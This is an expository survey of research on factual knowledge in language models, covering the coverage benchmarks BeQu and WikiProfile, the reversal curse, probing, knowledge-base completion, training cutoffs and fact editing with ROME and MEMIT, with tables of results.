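
Three models were also tested on 100 subjects from each of ten domains. The table shows precision and coverage for GPT-5.4 and F1 for all three models, in percent.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 coverage | GPT-5.4 F1 | DeepSeek V3.2 F1 | Llama 4 Scout F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 85.7 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 47.6 | 17.2 |
| Scientific concepts | 84.3 | 29.1 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 10.9 |
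| Works of art | 89.3 | 27.7 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 9.5 |
| Organizations | 87.6 | 27.1 | 41.4 | 30.8 | 8.8 |
| Cultural concepts | 84.0 | 24.8 | 38.3 | 31.7 | 5.3 |
| Animals | 87.4 | 22.2 | 35.4 | 40.6 | 6.5 |
| Locations | 81.6 | 20.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 8.5 |
| Artifacts | 83.9 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 32.2 | 8.1 |
| Plants | 92.1 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 33.2 | 6.3 |
| People | 81.6 | 13.5 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 4.2 |

All three models did best on events and worst on people. GPT-5.4 scored low on people partly because it returned an empty list for 32 of the 100, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other domain. Its coverage for the other 68 people works out to about 20%, similar to its scores for artifacts and locations. *Beyond Questions* suggests that safety training may have made GPT-5.4 reluctant to write about people.

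That doesn't explain DeepSeek V3.2's result. It wrote plenty about people, but the passages supported only 35% of it, compared with 66% for events. A randomly chosen person in Wikipedia is often obscure and may share a name with someone else, so people may really be harder for models.

Events may be easier partly because of their names. The titles of Wikipedia articles about elections and tournaments often include the year and the place, so a model can state several correct facts without having stored them. BERT's scores on LAMA benefited from names in the same way. BeQu doesn't remove subjects whose names reveal facts, and it doesn't choose equally popular subjects across domains, so the table can't show how much models know about each domain in general.

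### Subjects that don't exist

GPTKB's prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list for subjects the model doesn't know. To test whether models follow it, the researchers prompted them with 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "National Archive of Future Events". GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91.

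Of the three models, Llama 4 Scout wrote the least about real subjects but was the most likely to write about invented ones, so a short list doesn't show that a model recognizes what it doesn't know. However, the researchers counted every triple about an invented subject as a mistake without checking its content, so a model that described the National Archive of Future Events as fictional would also have been marked wrong.

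### Whether silence shows ignorance

A model may leave out a fact it has stored, as Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge about LLMpedia. BeQu provides good evidence that this happens, because the same model's coverage can change a lot when only the settings or prompt change.

Raising Claude Opus 4.6's thinking effort from low to high increased its coverage of the reference facts from 17% to 31% and cut the number of subjects for which it returned nothing from 90 to 15 out of 500. Its parameters were the same, so it must have already stored many of the additional facts. However, precision fell from 85% to 77%. Effort made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the small trials for LLMpedia, raising GPT-5 mini's effort from minimal to low increased the refuted share in its articles from 4.5% to 8.2%.

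Coverage also depends on the prompt. With the method of Cohen and colleagues, which prompts for one relation at a time, Llama 4 Scout's coverage rose from about 6% to 13%, but GPT-5.4's fell from about 25% to 21%, so neither prompt is better for every model. GPT-5.4 also wrote more when the prompt suggested larger numbers of facts. Its coverage rose from about 21% to 28% and then stopped rising, even when the prompt suggested up to 200 facts for popular subjects.

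The clearest case is a comparison of successive OpenAI models on 200 subjects. GPT-5 had an F1 of 16.5%, GPT-5.1 had 41.7% and GPT-5.2 had 23.4%, and nearly all of the difference came from coverage. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained that many facts in one release and lost them in the next. On FACTS Parametric, which consists of direct questions, GPT-5 scored twelve points higher than GPT-5.1. GPT-5 evidently stored many facts that it didn't output when prompted to list them all.

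Coverage on BeQu is therefore better understood as a measure of what a model writes without being asked about specific facts than of what it has stored. It is still useful to anyone who wants a model to write an overview of a subject, since a reader can't ask about a missing fact without knowing it exists. To find out how many of the missing facts the models had stored, the researchers would have to ask the models about each one.

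## WikiProfile: facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that answers a closed-book question wrongly may lack the fact or may only have failed to recall it. Adding a missing fact requires more training text or a larger model, while a different prompt may be enough for the model to recall a stored one. In 2026, researchers from Google and the Technion in Israel released WikiProfile, a benchmark that tries to distinguish the two cases by testing each fact in ten ways. Two earlier lines of research led to it.

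### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always before the description in one set of 30 facts and always after it in another set.

When a question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the exact description 50% of the time and the exact name 97% of the time. When the order was reversed, it got almost nothing right and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Adding more facts didn't help, and neither did including other facts in both orders.

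GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it has difficulty only when it must recall the fact from its parameters.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the names of those parents, it identified only 33% of the children, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as correct. This test is less conclusive, because GPT-4's training text is secret and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without any such training also named parents much more accurately than children.

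Changes in training can reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are too rare. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing the data for further training.

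### Right answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looks for stored facts inside the network. It scores a list of right and wrong answers to a question and defines knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Some scores use only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values while the model processes the question and answer. If the probe ranks the answers better than every output-based score, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

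The researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used an LLM to grade them. They trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not simply have memorized the test answers.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

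Overall, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, mainly because Llama 3 was good at checking answers when prompted to.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In these cases, Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. If the right answer had always been on the list, accuracy would have reached 32%.

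A probe might respond partly to general signs that an answer is plausible, which can be present even if the model hasn't stored the fact. Ranking the right answer above every wrong answer to the same question is better evidence of stored knowledge than judging answers one at a time, but it doesn't fully rule out this possibility. Probes also require access to a network's internal values, which companies don't give outsiders for their best models.

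### One fact, ten questions

WikiProfile tests a model's factual knowledge using only its answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and write ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

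Two of the questions measure whether the model has encoded the fact. Both give it the article's opening up to the words "along with bassist". One has the model continue the passage, and the other asks for the bassist's name. Four more questions come without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the other three. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

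Each model answers every question eight times, and an LLM judge marks the answers. If *c* answers to question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

This leaves out refusals and partially correct answers, which were rare. For a fact *f*, let *E* be the two questions with the passage and *Q* the four direct and reverse questions. Then

the model encodes *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*

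the model knows *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*

The researchers always measure encoding without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it hasn't stored. They measure knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
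| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

If a model continues the passage with "Bobby Paterson" in six of eight tries and answers both direct questions correctly, but names Deacon Blue when asked which band Paterson formed, the fact counts as encoded but not known. The profile is recall with thinking if the model names Love and Money after thinking, and recall failure if it still names Deacon Blue. If it had answered all four questions correctly without thinking, the profile would be direct recall.

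A model that can't complete the passage might still infer the answers from other facts about Glasgow's musicians, which would be inference without encoding. If it can't infer them either, the profile is encoding failure.

### What the 13 models had stored

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the 13 models. The first three columns add up to the percentage of facts encoded.

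| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know.

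Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the best models more than storage does. Calderon told Dickson (2026, *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*) that neither a larger model nor more data helps if the facts are already encoded. The Gemma 3 results only partly support this. From the smallest to the largest Gemma, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the largest model had encoded over five times as many facts, so it had far more to recall. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded and the largest 47%, so in this family size improved recall as well as storage.

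### Rare facts

To study rare facts, Calderon and colleagues compared the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the rarely viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the popular ones. It directly recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the rarely viewed pages and 85% of those from the popular ones, a much wider gap than for encoding. Most of the best models' errors on rare facts in WikiProfile were failures of recall, whereas earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts, such as those in PopQA, to models not having learned them.

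Comparing gaps in percentage points understates how much rarity still affects storage, because the encoding rates for rare and popular facts are both close to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. That is a ratio of eleven to one, though a rough one, since 0.5% of about 430 facts is only two facts. For failures of direct recall, the ratio was only 2.4 to one. In the three smallest Gemma models, the gap in recall was not much larger than the gap in encoding, even in percentage points.

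### Reverse questions and multiple choice

GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to the band would also have trouble picking the band from a list. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the work, Calderon and Yona (2026) describe the reversal curse as a recall problem.

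The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because the options put the band's name in the prompt. A model that has only learned to go from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson can start from each option and choose the one that leads to Paterson. It may also eliminate wrong options, such as Friends Again, which the question names as the other musicians' former band.

Some evidence also suggests that models store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training methods for reducing the reversal curse worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that normally comes first. Their measurements inside the models were consistent with a separate entry for each direction, and they found little sign of a single representation that served both.

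### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps models answer questions like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which is surprising because such questions have no steps to work through. In models trained to think, thinking made answers more consistent, with more of the eight answers correct. Calderon and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that thinking helps these models by making their answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, produced at least one correct answer more often but were consistently correct less often.

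Thinking helped much less with facts that a model had not encoded, recovering under 20% of them. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored. But facts that a model hasn't encoded are probably more obscure, and the model may lack the related facts it would need to infer them.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how this works by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 21% without thinking to 26% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 46% to 55% on a set of questions based on Wikidata. Extra computation therefore helps even when the text has no content. But the gain was smaller than with real thinking, and on SimpleQA Verified it shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

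Much of the remaining gain came from the content of the thinking. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to produce, much as WikiProfile's passages do. However, answers were more often wrong when the thinking contained invented facts.

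Models may not yet use thinking for recall as well as they could. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), four models trained to reason still did better on factual questions when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

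WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. These definitions would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if the questions were equally hard. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would have 99% of the facts encoded and 66% known. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions alone would produce a smaller gap than this. Still, the example is not far from GPT-5's 95% encoded and 62% known.

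GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure would be 17% if only the two direct questions counted, so roughly half of the 35% depends on also requiring the reverse direction.

Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry because they reason that reproducing a fact once shows that the model has stored it, while someone who knows a fact should be able to answer however the question is worded. This is a reasonable definition of knowledge, but the size of the gap depends partly on it.

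In 104 statistical tests, the researchers found no significant difference in success between the two wordings of a question, so awkward wording probably does not explain the failures. A model could still pass one wording and fail the other on many individual facts, as BERT did on LAMA's facts, if each wording failed about equally often. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, encoding remained nearly complete in the best models, and more than 10% of the facts still required thinking. The results for reverse questions also held when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded. None of these checks measures how large the gap would be if encoding and knowledge had to meet the same standard. A simple way to measure it would be to compare success on one question asked with the passage and one direct question asked without it.

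### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A typical passage has about 100 words, some of which may help a model guess the missing fact. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro remove facts that seemed too easy. For example, they told it to reject "South Africa" as the missing phrase in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma 3 encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the passage. But a stronger model knows more about the world and can guess better. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it can guess, since it could not have stored those facts.

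*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models with a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, which was often just a few letters. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token lowered accuracy. Even this small hint narrows down the answer, so the researchers also compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that the model had given about the same probability and that began answers of the same type. The models continued the correct ones with more confidence, even when the correct token was not among their top candidates. This is evidence that at least some of the corrected errors involved stored facts.

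### Who wrote and checked the questions

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote WikiProfile's questions and judged the answers, which might favour Google's models. A judge based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini's judgements on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. The researchers also read the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as faulty.

The choice of Wikipedia is a greater limitation, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Developers almost certainly train on it, and even the least viewed pages in the sample have an opening of at least 50 words. The finding that the best models encode 95 to 98% of the facts therefore doesn't extend to facts that appear only in a court decision or a local newspaper, where models may still fail mainly because they haven't stored the fact.

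### Whether every question draws on the same stored fact

Calling an error a failure of recall assumes that the model has stored a single fact that different questions can retrieve. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this with 230 well-known facts, such as countries' capitals and companies' headquarters. They used six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, and followed two versions of OLMo through training.

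If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that had learned a fact in one format should also produce it in any other format it could already handle. The seven-billion-parameter model failed to do this for 48% of the combinations of fact and format, and the 32-billion-parameter model failed for 50%. But the researchers assumed that a model could handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right in it, so some of the failures may mean only that the model was still poor at that format.

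Facts learned in multiple-choice or true-or-false form transferred especially badly to other formats. Excluding transfer to true-or-false questions, they transferred on time in 3 to 42% of cases, compared with 40 to 90% for facts the model had first learned to produce itself. This is another reason not to assume that a model that recognizes an answer in WikiProfile has stored it in a form it can recall.

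Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89%, but lowered accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. The researchers conclude that models store facts partly by task.

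These groups of components might instead be separate routes to a single stored fact, because switching off one route would also disrupt the answer in one format and leave the others intact. Elhelo and colleagues note that a group they find might not contain the whole fact, and that they haven't determined how many groups hold it.

Their last experiment suggests that reasoning could also help by letting a model reach a fact through components it normally uses for other question formats. They asked Gemma 2 which country a landmark is in, and switched off the components for the question format they were using. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. When they instead switched off the components for whichever other format lowered accuracy most, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for answers after reasoning.

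## Using a model as a database: adding, updating and correcting facts

Besides answering questions, a database has to list every answer to a query, return nothing when there is none, accept new facts and corrections, and show where each fact came from. Researchers have tested language models on most of these tasks.

### Replacing a knowledge base or helping to maintain one

Petroni and colleagues had hoped that a model might replace a knowledge base and save people the work of building one by hand. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, accepted that models have this advantage but argued that they would be more useful for helping people maintain knowledge bases. The paper's examples come from GPT-3, and many concern Alan Turing.

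GPT-3 could supply facts for which the major knowledge bases have no relation. For example, it named real colleagues of Turing's, such as Gordon Welchman. But it failed at things Wikidata does routinely. Wikidata records that Turing never married, while GPT-3's top completion of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington". Wikidata listed all 73 winners of the Turing Award, while GPT-3 mixed winners with other people and did not indicate where the list should end. GPT-3 also gave Warrington instead of Wilmslow as the town where Turing died, and an editor had no way to find and fix the cause of the error.

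The objection about empty answers has weakened since GPT-3, which only continued text, because developers now train models to decline when they are unsure. The objections about corrections and sources still apply to any model that stores its facts only in its parameters.

Razniewski and colleagues proposed using a model for second opinions on new database entries. Before adding a triple such as (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award), an editor would check the probability the model assigns to it and reject the triple if that probability is low. This should catch absurd entries, but it would also reject many true facts from the long tail, because models give those low probabilities too. If a model had learned a mistake from Wikipedia, the check would also let the same mistake through in a new entry.

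### Filling gaps in Wikidata

A model could also suggest facts that a knowledge base lacks. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) tested BERT on a random sample of nearly four million Wikidata facts, including many about subjects with no Wikipedia page. They ranked BERT's answers by confidence and measured what share of the facts it could supply before precision fell below 90%. For manufacturers, the share was 86% on the LAMA benchmark but 3% on the random sample. For capitals, it fell from 60% to 1%, and for native languages only from 68% to 61%.

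The researchers then had BERT fill real gaps. For most relations, they used a version with further training. They kept only its most confident answers, and people checked 50 per relation on the web. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), the same group did this with GPT-3. The table shows the percentage of answers that people rated as correct or likely. A dash means the relation was not in that study's final check.

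| Relation | BERT | GPT-3 | Statements GPT-3 could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | – | 92 | 18.2 million |
| Language a person speaks | 82 | 92 | 4.1 million |
| Native language | 82 | 82 | 3.9 million |
| Citizenship | 90 | 82 | 231,000 |
| Developer | 62 | 94 | 1,800 |
| Owner | – | 24 | 25,000 |
| Manufacturer | 22 | – | – |
| Capital | – | 14 | 107 |

In total, GPT-3 could add 27 million statements at about 90% precision. The first three rows account for 96% of them, so the result is mostly about languages. GPT-3 probably inferred many of these answers from names. For BERT, only 16% of the people in the native-language sample had an English Wikipedia article from which the model could have learned the fact. Inferring a language from a name made LAMA scores misleading, but it is useful for adding facts to a database as long as the answer is right.

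Ninety percent is still low for a database, since about 2.7 million of the new statements would be wrong. Veseli and colleagues note that Google kept an automatically built knowledge base out of use partly because it fell short of 99%. They suggest having people review a model's proposals, which they estimate would cut the cost of a hand-checked fact from $2 to about 40 cents.

*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) reports that models trained on triples from the knowledge base Wikidata got better at supplying missing facts, but did not keep improving as they memorized more triples.

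The annual LM-KBC challenge tests whether a model can produce complete database entries. Given a subject and a relation, the model must return every correct object, or an empty list if there is none. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) required all entrants to use the same model, Qwen3-8B. The winning system's average F1, which combines precision and coverage, was 0.44. It scored 0.89 on countries' land borders but only 0.08 on lists of award winners and 0.09 on the capacity of stadiums and other venues.

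For 2026, the organizers allowed models with up to 32 billion parameters and accepted numbers within 5% of the reference (AKBC, 2026), so scores from the two years are not directly comparable. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) reached 0.62 with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.30 for the organizers' baseline. Venue capacities (0.23) and award winners (0.37) were still the hardest.

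Much of REAP's score came from how it questioned the model, a kind of prompting that a database query doesn't need. On the validation questions, the same model scored 0.43 with a plain question and 0.65 with the full method, which includes an explicit check for whether the answer should be empty. For awards, the method asks about different periods separately and merges the lists. Without this split, the score on awards fell from 0.25 to zero, though the test had only ten awards.

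### Facts that change

A knowledge base can attach dates to a fact and keep the old version beside the new one. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced TempLAMA to test whether language models can distinguish the old version from the new one. TempLAMA has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions, each tied to a year, based on Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

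Ordinary training text seldom makes clear when a statement was true, so a model may learn both a player's old and new clubs and be confident of neither. Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of T5 on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, one of them with the year in front of each text. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. Adding the year raised the score modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 for 2010–2018 and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two following years. Updating the model also took less computation with the dates, because it could learn from newer articles without losing what it had learned from older ones.

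TempLAMA is a fairly weak test of whether a model uses the date. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that for 71% of TempLAMA's questions, the correct answer is the most frequent one for that subject, so a model can do well even if it ignores the year.

A model can store an updated fact and still answer with the old one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced its 10,035 communes with 3,321. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the reform and found that at least 20 knew of it. But when asked which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 named only the new province on at most 11% of questions. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

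The position of the date also mattered. A smaller follow-up turned thinking off and put the current date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the addresses. With thinking on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Old facts can also be harder to recall than new ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were 25 to 54% as accurate on questions that named a past edition of a medical guideline as on questions about the current edition.

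### When a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model's knowledge of a source can effectively end much earlier. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

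Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. For models trained on RedPajama, perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions older than 2023. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, so the old versions outnumbered the new one. Perplexity is measured over the whole text of a page, so it doesn't show whether the model would give the old or the new answer to a particular question.

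*LLMLagBench* (2025) instead estimates cutoffs from the dates at which models' scores on questions about events drop. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the estimate was September 2023, while the developer's date is mid-2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. For GPT-4o, all three dates were October 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that, conversely, a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff.

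Even a correct cutoff date suggests too sharp a boundary. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asks 200 questions about each month's financial news and fits a curve to the accuracy, with a high level, a decline and a low level. It reports the months when accuracy starts to fall and when it reaches the low level.

Asking a model whether it knows a fact is less reliable than testing it on that fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 76% of 2,226 tested facts but reported knowing only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it had reported not knowing.

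### Where a fact sits and how to edit it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents causal tracing, a method for finding the parameters that affect a fact. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. They run the model normally and save its internal values for every token at every layer.
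2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved value, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The values that helped most, apart from those near the end of the computation, were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its name, and that attention layers carry those facts to the end of the sentence.

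Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix *W* in one of these feed-forward layers. The matrix turns an input vector *k*, which represents the subject, into an output vector *v*, which carries information about that subject. ROME would change Turing's place of death from Warrington to Wilmslow as follows.

1. It runs the model on several short texts that end in "Alan Turing" and averages the layer's input vectors at the last token. This gives the key *k*\*.
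2. It searches for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model complete "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Wilmslow". A penalty discourages changes to what the model takes Turing to be.
3. It replaces *W* with a new matrix *Ŵ*:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* records which input vectors are common in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and *k*\* has length 1, the formula reduces to *Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ. An input at right angles to *k*\* produces the same output as before, while one that overlaps with *k*\* by 20% receives 20% of the change. An edit to Turing could therefore also affect subjects that the model represents in a similar way.

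Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL by inserting false facts, which the model could not already have learned. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in about 96% of cases when the question was reworded. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still the more probable one about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, lowered this figure to about 40%. However, a model can give the new answer a higher probability than the old one and still output something else.

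A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models stored as many facts per parameter without feed-forward layers as with them, so facts can be stored elsewhere.

### The consequences of an edit

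One change to the world usually alters several facts. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also identify Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. Some of its questions require an inference like this one, some use another name for the subject, and others check that unrelated facts stayed the same. ROME and the other editing methods tested often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

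A knowledge base doesn't update every related entry either. If an editor corrects Jack's father in Wikidata, the entry for Jack's siblings stays the same until someone changes it. But a query for the other children of Jack's father would use the correction immediately, because it looks up the father first and then his children.

Databases also need many corrections, and in a model these can interfere with one another. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then broke down abruptly.

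In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct mistakes that models had actually made on question-answering tests. Single edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. One reason was that earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer's tokens as it generated its answer, so a wrong first word could not affect the rest. The methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, about a tenth of the number of communes that Vietnam's reform alone changed in one day.

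### Adding facts by further training

Developers can also continue training a model on new text. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with WikiDYK, a benchmark of 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column. One fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. Training repeated each fact about 1,000 times, as plain text, as generated questions or as text with hidden phrases to restore. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to direct questions, to questions that also require older knowledge, and to questions about older knowledge alone.

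| Model | Direct | Combined | Older knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 1.9 | 1.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain text | 1.5 | 0.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generated questions | 6.9 | 1.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden phrases | 16.1 | 3.2 | 42.0 |
| Flan-T5 770M, hidden phrases | 46.1 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
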